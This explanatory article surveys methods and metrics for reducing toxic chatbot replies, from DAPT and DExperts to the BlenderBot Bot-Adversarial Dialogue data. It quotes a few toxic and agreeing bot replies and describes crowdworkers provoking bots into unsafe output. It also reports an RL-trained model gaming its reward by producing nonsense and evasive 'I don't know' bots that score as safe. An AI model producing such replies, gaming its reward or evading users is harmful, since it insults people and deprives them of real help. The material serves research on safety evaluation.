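# Baselines for reducing toxic replies in dialogue systems, and how they are compared

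## Toxic replies and what a baseline comparison measures

A dialogue system, or chatbot, is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Current ones run on language models, which learn from very large collections of human writing and pick up the insults and prejudices in it. A toxic reply insults, demeans or threatens a person or group, or endorses another speaker's statement that does. Researchers who propose a way to reduce such replies test it against baselines, which are existing methods and the untreated model, known as the base model. Researchers often use these comparisons to test whether a method that acts during generation can match one that retrains the model, and whether giving the model a style or a persona makes it safer. Published rankings conflict, partly because researchers differ in what they count as a failure, how they score it and what they keep constant.

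### How a dialogue model produces a reply

A dialogue model takes the conversation so far as input and builds its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and a sampling rule picks the next token. That token joins the input, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole reply Y to a message X is therefore a product, which Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, wrote out in this form:

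p(Y | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | X, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | X, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The sampling rule has a large effect on the replies a model produces. Suppose the candidates for the next token are "good" with a probability of 0.6, "fine" with 0.3 and "awful" with 0.1. Plain sampling picks "awful" one time in ten. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.9, which excludes "awful". Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 0.1 raises each one to the tenth power before rescaling, which gives "good" more than 99.9%. Beam search is deterministic. It extends several promising partial replies in parallel and returns the one with the highest score.

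The conversation is part of the input, so the user's words shift all of these probabilities. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) observed that their models often copied the input, and warned that a model trained only on clean text might still repeat a user's offensive language.

### Two ways to fail

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) named two kinds of failure. In the instigator effect, or Tay effect, the system itself produces harmful content. Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft shut down over its offensive posts. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives a mild example: "You're just being a real dummy." In the yea-sayer effect, or ELIZA effect, the system goes along with harmful content from the user. ELIZA was an early chatbot that repeated users' phrases back to them. In another example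 from Sun and colleagues, a user applauds a man for using violence and the bot replies, "I agree, I would like to see this happen."

An insult can be recognised from the reply alone, but a reply that expresses agreement may be toxic only because of the message it answers. A classifier that takes only the reply as input cannot detect that toxicity because it lacks the earlier message.

*SafetyKit* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) tested the two failures separately. For the instigator effect, it sent several chatbots messages ranging from harmless to hostile and counted offensive replies. For the yea-sayer effect, it sent 510 statements that applied a negative adjective to a social group and checked whether the reply affirmed the statement. Agreement was hard to count, and for DialoGPT, a dialogue model trained on Reddit threads, the measured share of affirming replies ranged from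 4% to 76% depending on the tool. More than half of DialoGPT's replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and went on to agree, so a tool that counted any negation as disagreement missed nearly all of them. The two failures can also overlap. Kuki, a largely rule-based chatbot, had often repeated part of the user's offensive message in the replies that every tool flagged.

### Where the methods act

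Fine-tuning methods change the model's weights through further training. They may train the model on text from which a classifier has removed toxic passages, or on a set of model answers. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for acceptable replies. Sampling-based methods change how the model generates or selects its reply without changing the weights. One family, guided decoding, adjusts the next-token probabilities using a second model, a classifier or a second prompt. A word blocklist does this more crudely, by setting the probability of each listed word to zero. Activation steering changes the model's internal signals during generation.

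Other methods change only the prompt, by adding an instruction, example exchanges or a description of a character for the model to play (persona conditioning). Filters work on the finished reply. Rejection sampling, also called best-of-n sampling, generates several replies and keeps those that a scoring model rates highest, while a two-stage system replaces a flagged reply with a prepared one.

Papers group methods for reducing toxicity in different ways. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020) uses two groups, data-based and decoding-based. *Recent Advances towards Safe, Responsible, and Moral Dialogue Systems* (Deng, Sun et al., 2023) groups methods by stage: data preparation, training, generation, and the pipeline around the model. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) adds a group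 for methods that edit internal representations. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) groups methods by what they require, such as retraining, a trained helper model or a hand-written prompt.

Some methods don't fit a single category. GeDi uses a second model, trained to separate toxic from non-toxic text, to reweight the base model's next tokens. Deng and colleagues list it under training, while Saglam and Kalogerias mark it as needing a trained helper but no retraining. Both descriptions are correct, because "no retraining" usually refers only to the base model. Control tokens also involve both training and use. Xu and colleagues had a classifier label each training example "safe" or "unsafe", trained the model with those labels in the input, and fixed the label at "safe" during use. They also used a safety classifier to rewrite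 the training targets. This trained the filter's behavior into the model's weights, so the finished chatbot no longer needed the classifier.

### The measures, worked on eight replies

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a base model and a treated model each produce four replies to each of two user messages, "I missed my bus again" and "My neighbours are idiots". An automatic scorer gives every reply a toxicity score between 0 and 1. A third bot always replies "I don't know".

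| | Scores, bus message | Scores, neighbours message | Flagged | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 37.5% | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Treated model | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 25% | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| "I don't know" | 0.02 each time | 0.02 each time | 0% | 0.02 | 0 |

The percentage flagged is the share of all replies with a toxicity score at or above a threshold, usually 0.5. The base model has three such replies out of eight, and the treated model has two.

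Expected maximum toxicity takes the worst reply to each prompt and averages over prompts. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) gives a formula for it, in which P is the set of prompts and t the scorer:

EMT = (1/|P|) × Σ over prompts p of max over i of t(reply i to p)

Expected maximum toxicity, the average of each prompt's highest reply score, is (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55 for the base model and (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.60 for the treated model. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one reply that reaches the threshold, which is one of two for the base model and both for the treated model. Gehman and colleagues introduced these two measures in 2020 to separate how toxic the worst replies are from how often toxicity occurs.

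So the treatment reduced the number of toxic replies but did worse on both other measures, because the remaining toxic replies were spread over more prompts. A paper could truthfully report either result. Papers still use different measures. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports the highest score in the whole test, and by that measure the treated model again does better, with 0.6 against the baseline's 0.9.

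Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and researchers take lower values as a sign of fluency. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. If the four tokens of "Buses are awful.", counting the full stop, have probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, or 4. This means the scoring model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If the base model's replies to the bus message have perplexities of 4, 6, 8 and 10, and those to the neighbours message 5, 7, 9 and 15, the mean is 8. Replacing the last reply with gibberish that has a perplexity of 200 raises the mean to about 31, so a few broken replies can dominate the figure.

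Li and colleagues measured variety with distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of generated words. Suppose the base model's replies to the bus message are "That sounds annoying", "That sounds tiring", "Buses are awful" and "Take the train". They contain 12 words, 10 of them different, so distinct-1 is 10/12, or 0.83. They contain 7 different word pairs, so distinct-2 is 7/12, or 0.58. The replies to the neighbours message are "I completely agree", "They sound stupid", "Neighbours are morons" and "Total idiots, clearly". No word repeats, so distinct-1 is 1. The average distinct-1 over the two prompts is 0.92, but pooling all 24 words first gives 21/24, or 0.88, because "are" occurs in both sets. In *DExperts*, a paper on a guided-decoding method, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) averaged per prompt, so their figures are not comparable with pooled ones.

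Head-to-head human preference replaces the scorer with a rater, who sees two replies to the same message and picks the less toxic one. If the eight replies from each model are paired in table order, a rater who agreed with every score would prefer the treated model four times and the base model three times, with one tie. But the base model's low-scoring reply to the neighbours message is "I completely agree", and a rater who has read the user's message will probably reject it, which makes the result five to two. Liu and colleagues gave 960 such pairs to three raters each, and asked separately which text was less toxic, more fluent and more to the point. A preference shows which reply is less toxic, but not how toxic either one is. In one of the toy pairs, the replies score 0.6 and 0.7, and both are insults.

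### Why safety scores need a measure of quality beside them

The "I don't know" bot beats both models on every toxicity measure in the table. Xu and colleagues discussed this kind of bot in 2020. They noted that a model that evades every turn is inoffensive "but far from engaging", so they plotted safety and engagingness on separate axes.

Dialogue models drift towards evasive replies such as "I don't know" even without safety training. Li and colleagues found that phrase in 0.45% of the sentences in a large set of film subtitles, a high rate for a single phrase, and models trained on that set gave it a high probability after almost any question. After "How old are you?", one model gave "I don't know" an average log probability of −0.79 (a perplexity of about 2.2), against −1.64 (about 5.2) for "Twenty-five". An evasive bot can therefore also score better on perplexity, the usual check on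 quality, so a treatment that merely makes a model blander may appear both safer and more fluent. Distinct-1 and human ratings of interest or relevance do detect blandness. For example, four copies of "I don't know" contain 3 different words out of 12, which gives a Distinct-1 of 0.25.

Evasive replies are not always acceptable, even on safety grounds. Dinan and colleagues' annotators agreed that "I'm not sure what you mean by that" does not affirm a hateful statement, but they doubted that it was an appropriate response to one.

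### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison depends first on the base model, since a model that produces few toxic replies leaves a method little to remove. Testing every method on the same base model can be difficult. Saglam and Kalogerias compared their method, TIDE, with six others on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Most of the six depended on parts built for GPT-2, so on newer models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, TIDE could be compared with only two of them, the guided-decoding methods RAD and SASA.

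The choice of prompts can reverse how two chatbots rank. In Dinan and colleagues' test with 180 harmless messages, at least one tool flagged 2.8% of replies from the larger version of BlenderBot, Facebook's 2020 chatbot, and 8.9% of DialoGPT's. On 180 messages from people trying to provoke a bot, the rates were 23.3% for BlenderBot and 19.4% for DialoGPT. The second gap is seven replies and could be chance, but BlenderBot no longer had a clear lead.

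Sampling settings and the number of samples differ widely even among papers that use the same measures. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model, uses prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection of web sentence openings. Like their study, it samples 25 replies to each prompt, but it uses a different sampling rule and allows replies five times as long.

| Study | Replies per prompt | Sampling rule | Length limit |
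|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | 25 | nucleus, p = 0.9 | 20 tokens |
| *GLaM* | 25 | top-k of 40, temperature 1 | 100 tokens |
| *PolygloToxicityPrompts* | 10 | temperature 0.7 | 512 tokens |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | 3 | temperature 0.1 | 20 tokens |

At a temperature of 0.1, SASA reduced GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity only from 0.591 to 0.579 at best, a smaller reduction than its own paper had reported. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute this to the peaked distribution, where one token holds nearly all the probability and a modest adjustment changes nothing. Under beam search, every repeat yields the same reply, so a maximum over several samples is meaningless.

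Expected maximum toxicity rises with the number of samples. In Gehman and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 without any prompt had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100. Toxicity probability, the chance of at least one toxic reply, also rises. If each reply independently has a 3% chance of being toxic, this probability is 1 − 0.97ᵏ for k replies, or 9% with three and 53% with 25. Gehman and colleagues drew only ten samples per prompt from PPLM, a slow guided-decoding method, but 25 from the methods they compared it with, which made PPLM look better by comparison.

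The scorer has to stay the same too, but in most of this literature its name stayed the same while the model behind it changed. The usual scorer has been the Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text without the surrounding conversation. Jigsaw retrained the underlying model without version numbers, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Rescoring Gehman and colleagues' prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49% and changed the order of 37 language models on a public benchmark. Saglam and Kalogerias reran every baseline for this reason. That will no longer be possible with Perspective after December 31, 2026, when the service ends, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Some researchers already use other tools, such as the classifier Detoxify, which produced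 the scores in *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026).

Grading every method with the same scorer can still favour one of them. TIDE queries Perspective while it runs and stops once a reply scores below 0.5, so Perspective is used both to help select the replies and to grade them. On GPT-2, TIDE left 0.3% of prompts with a toxic reply, against 4.6% for the best baseline. Saglam and Kalogerias also graded the replies with Detoxify, and TIDE still had lower toxicity at comparable perplexity.

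## The standard baselines from text continuation: filtered training and guided decoding

A chatbot's reply continues a conversation, so methods for controlling how a language model continues a text can also control a chatbot. Dialogue researchers therefore took most of their baselines from work on text continuation, in which a model receives the start of a passage and writes the next few words. Five of these methods recur in the dialogue papers. DAPT and ATCON train the model further, while PPLM, GeDi and DExperts steer its output during generation.

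### Half-sentences from the web

Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts, the usual test set for these methods, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored individual sentences with Perspective and drew 25,000 from each quarter of its scale, because a random sample would have contained few toxic ones. They then used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. This left 21,744 prompts with a toxicity score of at least 0.5 and 77,272 with a lower score. The prompts average about 12 tokens.

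Half of the full sentences scored as toxic, but fewer than a quarter of the prompts did, so at least a third of the non-toxic prompts must be openings of toxic sentences. The non-toxic group is therefore not a sample of ordinary text. Untreated GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation among 25 for 48% of the non-toxic prompts and 88% of the toxic ones.

Each prompt has a single writer, so the test measures how readily a model produces toxic text itself, but not how readily it agrees with a toxic user. The scorer, Perspective, is also imperfect. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 GPT-2 texts themselves, they agreed with it on 80%.

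### Further training: DAPT and ATCON

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continues the model's original training on selected text. Gehman and colleagues kept the 2% of web documents with the lowest toxicity scores, about 150,000 documents, and trained GPT-2 on them for three passes. The model was still trained to predict the next token, with no penalty for toxic words, but the new training text contained very few of them.

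On non-toxic prompts, DAPT lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.51 to 0.37 and toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.23. Perplexity on separate web text rose only from 18.0 to 18.6. In a control copy trained on the most toxic 2%, toxicity probability rose to 0.77, so the reduction came from the choice of text rather than the extra training itself.

ATCON, short for attribute conditioning, uses control tokens. Gehman and colleagues put a "toxic" or "non-toxic" token in front of each document in a random sample and trained GPT-2 on the result. During the test, they put the non-toxic token before every prompt. Expected maximum toxicity fell only to 0.49, probably because toxic documents were rare. About 2.1% of the collection scored as toxic, so a random sample of 150,000 documents would give the model only about 3,000 toxic examples to learn from. Dialogue researchers later applied both methods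 to DialoGPT.

### Changing the next token: PPLM, GeDi and DExperts

Gehman and colleagues also tried two simple changes to generation. Blocking a list of swearwords and slurs lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.51 to 0.48. Vocabulary shifting, which learns a fixed toxicity value for every token and adjusts that token's score accordingly, lowered it to 0.46. Both methods treat a word the same way whatever comes before it, whereas PPLM, GeDi and DExperts compute their adjustments from the text so far.

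*Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) introduced PPLM. The idea starts from a rule of probability:

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) × p(a | x)

Here x is a text and a is a desired attribute, such as being non-toxic. A language model provides p(x) and a classifier provides p(a | x), so the language model doesn't need to be retrained.

To apply the rule, PPLM changes the model's hidden states, the internal values it uses to compute next-token probabilities. A small classifier reads these states and estimates how toxic the text is. PPLM then computes the gradient to find the direction in which a small change to the states would most reduce that estimate. It moves the states slightly in that direction, usually repeats this about ten times, and lets the model compute new probabilities from the changed states. It repeats the whole process for each token. In Gehman and colleagues' tests, PPLM took 14 seconds per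 continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

PPLM had the lowest scores in that study. Its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.17, compared with 0.23 for DAPT, but PPLM was scored on ten samples per prompt and DAPT on 25. If samples are independent and every prompt carries the same risk, 0.17 over ten samples corresponds to 1 − 0.83^2.5, or 0.37, over 25. Unequal risks would lower that figure, but not below 0.17. DAPT's 0.23 falls between 0.17 and 0.37, so these results do not show which method was better. PPLM also used a larger version of GPT-2 and sampled only from the ten most likely tokens.

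Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a much faster way to use a classifier. An ordinary classifier would have to read the text once for every possible next token, and GPT-2 has about 50,000 of them. GeDi uses a second, smaller language model trained with control tokens, much like ATCON. That model reads the text twice at each step, once after a "non-toxic" marker and once after a "toxic" marker, and each reading gives probabilities for all possible next tokens. Bayes' rule turns the two sets of probabilities into a classification. With equal prior odds, it is:

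P(non-toxic | text) = P(text | non-toxic) / [P(text | non-toxic) + P(text | toxic)]

GeDi then multiplies the base model's probability for each token by this value raised to a power ω, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

In this example, the opening is "My neighbours are" and only the next word matters. The helper gives "loud" a probability of 0.04 after the non-toxic marker and 0.02 after the toxic one, so its non-toxic probability is 0.04/0.06, or 0.67. For "idiots", the values are 0.001 and 0.019, which gives 0.05. If the base model assigns "idiots" 0.5 and "loud" 0.3, then with ω = 2 the new weights are 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.00125 for "idiots" and 0.3 × 0.67² = 0.13 for "loud", which makes "loud" about a hundred times as likely.

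The division also cancels out most of what the two readings have in common. For example, a helper trained on online comments makes comment-like words more probable after either marker. The full method also discards tokens with a low non-toxic probability and scales the probabilities by text length.

Krause and colleagues had people rate 100 texts from each model for toxicity, from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic). The average was 1.45 for GPT-2 and 1.17 for the main version of GeDi, and raters also scored GeDi's language slightly higher. GeDi needed 0.095 seconds per token, against 3.116 for PPLM. However, the toxicity test compared GeDi only with untreated GPT-2. The study compared GeDi's text with PPLM's only in a test of positive and negative tone.

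### A DExperts step with a = 2

DExperts drops the classification step and combines the scores of three language models directly. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the expert, on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They fine-tuned another, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. For every candidate token, each model produces a logit, the score that softmax turns into a probability. The combined probability is:

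softmax(z + a(z_expert − z_anti-expert))

The base model's logit is z, and a sets the strength of the adjustment. The same three-word example, with invented logits, shows one step with a = 2, the value Liu and colleagues used.

| Next word | Base logit | Expert minus anti-expert | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiots | 2.0 | −1.5 | 2.0 − 3.0 = −1.0 | 51% | 2% |
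| loud | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5 | 31% | 73% |
| kind | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 19% | 24% |

Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. For "idiots", this gives e² = 7.39 out of 14.59 (about 51%) before the adjustment and e⁻¹ = 0.37 out of 16.61 (about 2%) afterwards. The base model's most likely word becomes very unlikely because its logit is much higher under the anti-expert than under the expert.

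Before this step, DExperts uses nucleus sampling to discard tokens that are unlikely under the base model. The experts can therefore only redistribute probability among the remaining tokens. This protects fluency, but if every remaining token is toxic, the experts cannot restore a less toxic one.

### The DExperts comparison

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They used 10,000 of the non-toxic prompts for every method except PPLM, which they ran on only 1,000 because it was slow. Each method generated 25 continuations per prompt. In the table, the size after "DExperts" is that of the expert and anti-expert, and time is in seconds per continuation.

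| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct-1 / 2 / 3 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untreated | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.58 / 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.094 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.58 / 0.86 / 0.86 | 25.39 |
| Expert alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.58 / 0.86 / 0.86 | not given |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.57 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.094 |
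| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.62 / 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.58 / 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.248 |
| DExperts, small | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.56 / 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.186 |
| DExperts, medium | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.51 | 0.57 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.240 |
| DExperts, large | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.58 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.334 |

DExperts had the lowest toxicity, and its large version was nearly as fluent as DAPT. GeDi was also less toxic than DAPT, but its perplexity was almost twice as high. PPLM, the best method in Gehman and colleagues' table, barely reduced toxicity in this comparison, even though Liu and colleagues had tuned it on twenty prompts and chosen a step size ten times as large as the earlier one.

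In the table, methods that act during generation do better than retraining, but the methods also differ in their training data. DAPT learns only from clean text, whereas DExperts also learns from toxic comments, which seem to account for much of its advantage. Sampling directly from the expert, which had seen only non-toxic comments, gave a toxicity score of 0.485, while using the anti-expert without the expert gave 0.352. With experts trained on only about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of non-toxic text, DExperts still reached roughly GeDi's level of toxicity.

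DExperts also requires training. Liu and colleagues needed about 16 hours on one GPU to fine-tune the large expert and anti-expert, and about three hours for the small pair. But DExperts can work on a base model whose weights are secret. OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 returned only the 100 most likely next tokens, and by adjusting their probabilities, DExperts lowered the expected maximum toxicity of Ada, a version of GPT-3, from 0.525 to 0.293.

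Human raters found a smaller difference. They judged DExperts less toxic than untreated GPT-2 10% more often than the reverse, and rated the two equally fluent. The raters compared single continuations. These may seldom be toxic even when the worst of 25 often is, so many pairs may have contained no toxic text.

### Reinforcement learning first, DAPT second

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, obtained a different ranking. Their own method fine-tunes GPT-2 by reinforcement learning. The model writes a continuation, and a classifier assigns a positive reward if the text is non-toxic and a negative reward if it is toxic. Training then makes the continuation's tokens more likely if it received a higher reward than the model's default continuation, which is produced by always choosing the most likely token.

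The reward also contains a penalty for moving away from the original model:

R = r − β log(π/π₀)

Here r is the classifier's reward, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and original models assign to the text, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model learned to avoid toxicity by writing nonsense, such as repeating the fragment "cour".

Faal and colleagues trained the classifier on the annotated comments that Liu and colleagues had used for their experts. They also trained it to recognise which social groups a comment mentions, because toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless sentences about minorities. They tested on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 20 continuations each.

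| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untreated | 0.642 | 0.357 | 0.700 | 0.234 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| DAPT | 0.487 | 0.287 | 0.454 | 0.139 |
| PPLM | 0.606 | 0.426 | 0.657 | 0.337 |
| DExperts | 0.684 | 0.343 | 0.668 | 0.216 |

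Both fine-tuning methods, reinforcement learning and DAPT, beat both guided-decoding methods, PPLM and DExperts. DExperts had a higher expected maximum toxicity than untreated GPT-2 on toxic prompts, as did PPLM on non-toxic prompts. Reinforcement learning also reduced toxicity the most, followed by DAPT, on a separate set of prompts from Wikipedia about people of different genders, races and religions. On the prompts about women, for example, toxicity probability was 0.525 for GPT-2, 0.298 for DAPT and 0.022 for reinforcement learning.

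Reinforcement learning kept perplexity close to GPT-2's on most of the Wikipedia prompts, but perplexity rose from 71 to 95 on those about religion. Faal and colleagues reported perplexity only for GPT-2, DAPT and their own method, so their results do not show how the guided-decoding methods compare in fluency.

### Why the order differs

The toxic prompts in Faal and colleagues' study cannot be the whole reason its results differ from those of Liu and colleagues, who tested only non-toxic prompts, because DAPT beat DExperts on Faal and colleagues' non-toxic prompts as well. Cao, Fatemi and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Features for Efficient Multi-Subject Controlled Text Generation*, tested their own guided-decoding method on 10,000 toxic prompts. DExperts did better than DAPT in that comparison, scoring 0.38 against 0.48, which is further evidence against this explanation.

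The scorer probably changed between the two studies. For the same 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and the same sampling rule, expected maximum toxicity on non-toxic prompts was 0.51 in Gehman and colleagues' study and 0.357 in Faal and colleagues'. The later study drew five fewer samples per prompt, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Cao and colleagues also found lower scores than earlier papers, attributed them to an update of Perspective, and rescored every baseline. DExperts still beat DAPT after rescoring. An update shifts all the scores in a study, so it would reverse the order of the methods only if it affected them very unequally.

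Comparing each method with the untreated model in the same study removes most of this shift. The next table gives the change in expected maximum toxicity, calculated from the published scores.

| Study | Prompts | DAPT | PPLM | DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | non-toxic | −27% | −37% | not tested |
| Gehman and colleagues | toxic | −24% | −31% | not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | non-toxic | −19% | −1% | −40% |
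| Faal and colleagues | non-toxic | −19% | +19% | −4% |
| Faal and colleagues | toxic | −24% | −6% | +7% |
| Cao and colleagues | toxic | −27% | −3% | −42% |

DAPT's effect is consistent, between 19% and 27% in every row, although Cao and colleagues' row is not an independent test because they reused Gehman and colleagues' published DAPT texts. DExperts' effect is less consistent. It removed about 40% in two studies but had almost no effect in the third, by Faal and colleagues.

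Different settings are the most likely cause. Faal and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2 as the base model, whereas Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 Large. Using small experts should not have mattered by itself, since they gave the lowest toxicity in Liu and colleagues' table. The strength a would matter a great deal, but Faal and colleagues do not list it among their DExperts settings.

PPLM's results vary even more. Its step size was 0.02 in the studies by Gehman and colleagues and by Faal and colleagues, and 0.20 in Liu and colleagues' study, yet the two studies with the same step size disagree most. Cao and colleagues also reused Gehman and colleagues' PPLM texts, and the score on toxic prompts rose from 0.52 to 0.64, while DAPT's fell from 0.57 to 0.48. The rise in PPLM's score is hard to explain, and a general drop in Perspective's scores cannot account for both changes.

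Reinforcement learning would still lead without the weak DExperts result. If DExperts had reduced toxicity by its usual 40%, it would have scored about 0.21 on Faal and colleagues' non-toxic prompts, ahead of DAPT (0.287) but still well behind reinforcement learning (0.118). Reinforcement learning did have an advantage over the baselines, because Faal and colleagues trained it on the remaining prompts of RealToxicityPrompts, which closely resemble the test prompts.

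### What researchers still compare with in 2026

In *Detoxification for LLM* (April 2026), Shao, Wang and colleagues still used DExperts as a baseline, five years after its publication. They mentioned DAPT, PPLM and GeDi as earlier work but did not run them. Their other two published baselines were LM-Steer (2024), which applies a learned linear change to the model's word representations, and UniDetox (2025), which uses guided decoding to generate a small set of non-toxic training texts and then fine-tunes the model on them.

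Shao and colleagues' own method, HSPD, also uses guided decoding to prepare training data. It prompts a language model to rewrite a hateful text harmlessly. At each step, it lowers the scores of tokens that are much more likely under a small model trained on hateful text than under the rewriting model. HSPD produces 18 versions of each text and keeps the one with the best combination of low toxicity and similar meaning. It then fine-tunes the target model on 640 of these rewrites. This is the only change to the model, so it generates text as fast as before.

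The test used 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt, as in Gehman and colleagues' setup, but its prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about social groups, and Detoxify was used to score the continuations. The table gives expected maximum toxicity for the kinds of hate that the rewritten texts covered.

| Base model | Untreated | LM-Steer | DExperts | UniDetox | HSPD |
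|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

DExperts reduced toxicity by 38% on Falcon-7B but only 9% on GPT2-XL, although Shao and colleagues tried twenty strengths up to 2.0. The two methods that fine-tune on generated text did better on most of the models. HSPD's lead may be somewhat inflated, because Detoxify helped select its training texts and also scored the results. On hate about disability, which the rewrites did not cover, UniDetox did slightly better than HSPD with OPT-6.7B (0.21 against 0.24).

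HSPD also made the models' language less varied. On LLaMA2-7B, distinct-2 fell from 0.41 to 0.21 and perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4, while UniDetox had a distinct-2 of 0.22 and a perplexity of 7.0. HSPD also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 40.9% to 38.6%.

Shao and colleagues also varied how they produced the rewrites. For LLaMA2-7B, an instruction without guided decoding gave a score of 0.29, about the same as UniDetox. Adding ordinary contrastive decoding, which has the same formula as DExperts with only an anti-expert, gave 0.19, slightly better than the 0.21 from HSPD's new decoding rule. The new rule mattered more on GPT2-XL, where it lowered the score from 0.48 to 0.27 in a simplified version of the method.

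## BlenderBot: filtering replies compared with training safety into the model

RealToxicityPrompts contains only half-sentences from the web, whereas a chatbot's users may set out to provoke it. In 2020, Xu and colleagues at Facebook AI Research hired crowdworkers to provoke several chatbots. They used the conversations to compare adding a filter to a chatbot with training the chatbot not to need one. Their base model was the 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, which was trained on 1.5 billion Reddit examples and then on smaller sets of conversations in which crowdworkers showed personality, empathy and knowledge.

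### How crowdworkers built the BAD data

The data set is called Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, or BAD. Each worker held a 14-turn conversation with a bot and was told to chat naturally while trying to make it say something unsafe. After every reply, the worker estimated how many people would consider it unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under 50%, or at least half. Three other workers then labelled the messages. In the conference version of the study, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) counted a bot's reply as unsafe if the worker who drew it out chose the highest category, or if at least half of all its raters considered it unsafe.

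Many workers began by swearing at the bot, which existing classifiers could detect. The researchers therefore rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics. Workers then wrote fewer unsafe messages themselves but drew more unsafe replies from the bots. They also succeeded more often with practice, and later in each conversation, probably because they had found that bot's weak points.

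The result was 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and bots wrote a third of those. Bots replied offensively to about one in three offensive messages and to 12.9% of safe ones. Raters often disagreed about what was offensive. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Four ways to make the chatbot safer

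In the two-stage system, a safety classifier checks both the user's message and BlenderBot's draft reply. If it flags either, the system sends a non-sequitur proposing a new topic, such as paddleboarding, chosen at random from a list of 1,087. Checking the user's message helps catch replies that agree with unsafe messages, such as DialoGPT's "That sounds like fun" after a worker described stealing from people in the park.

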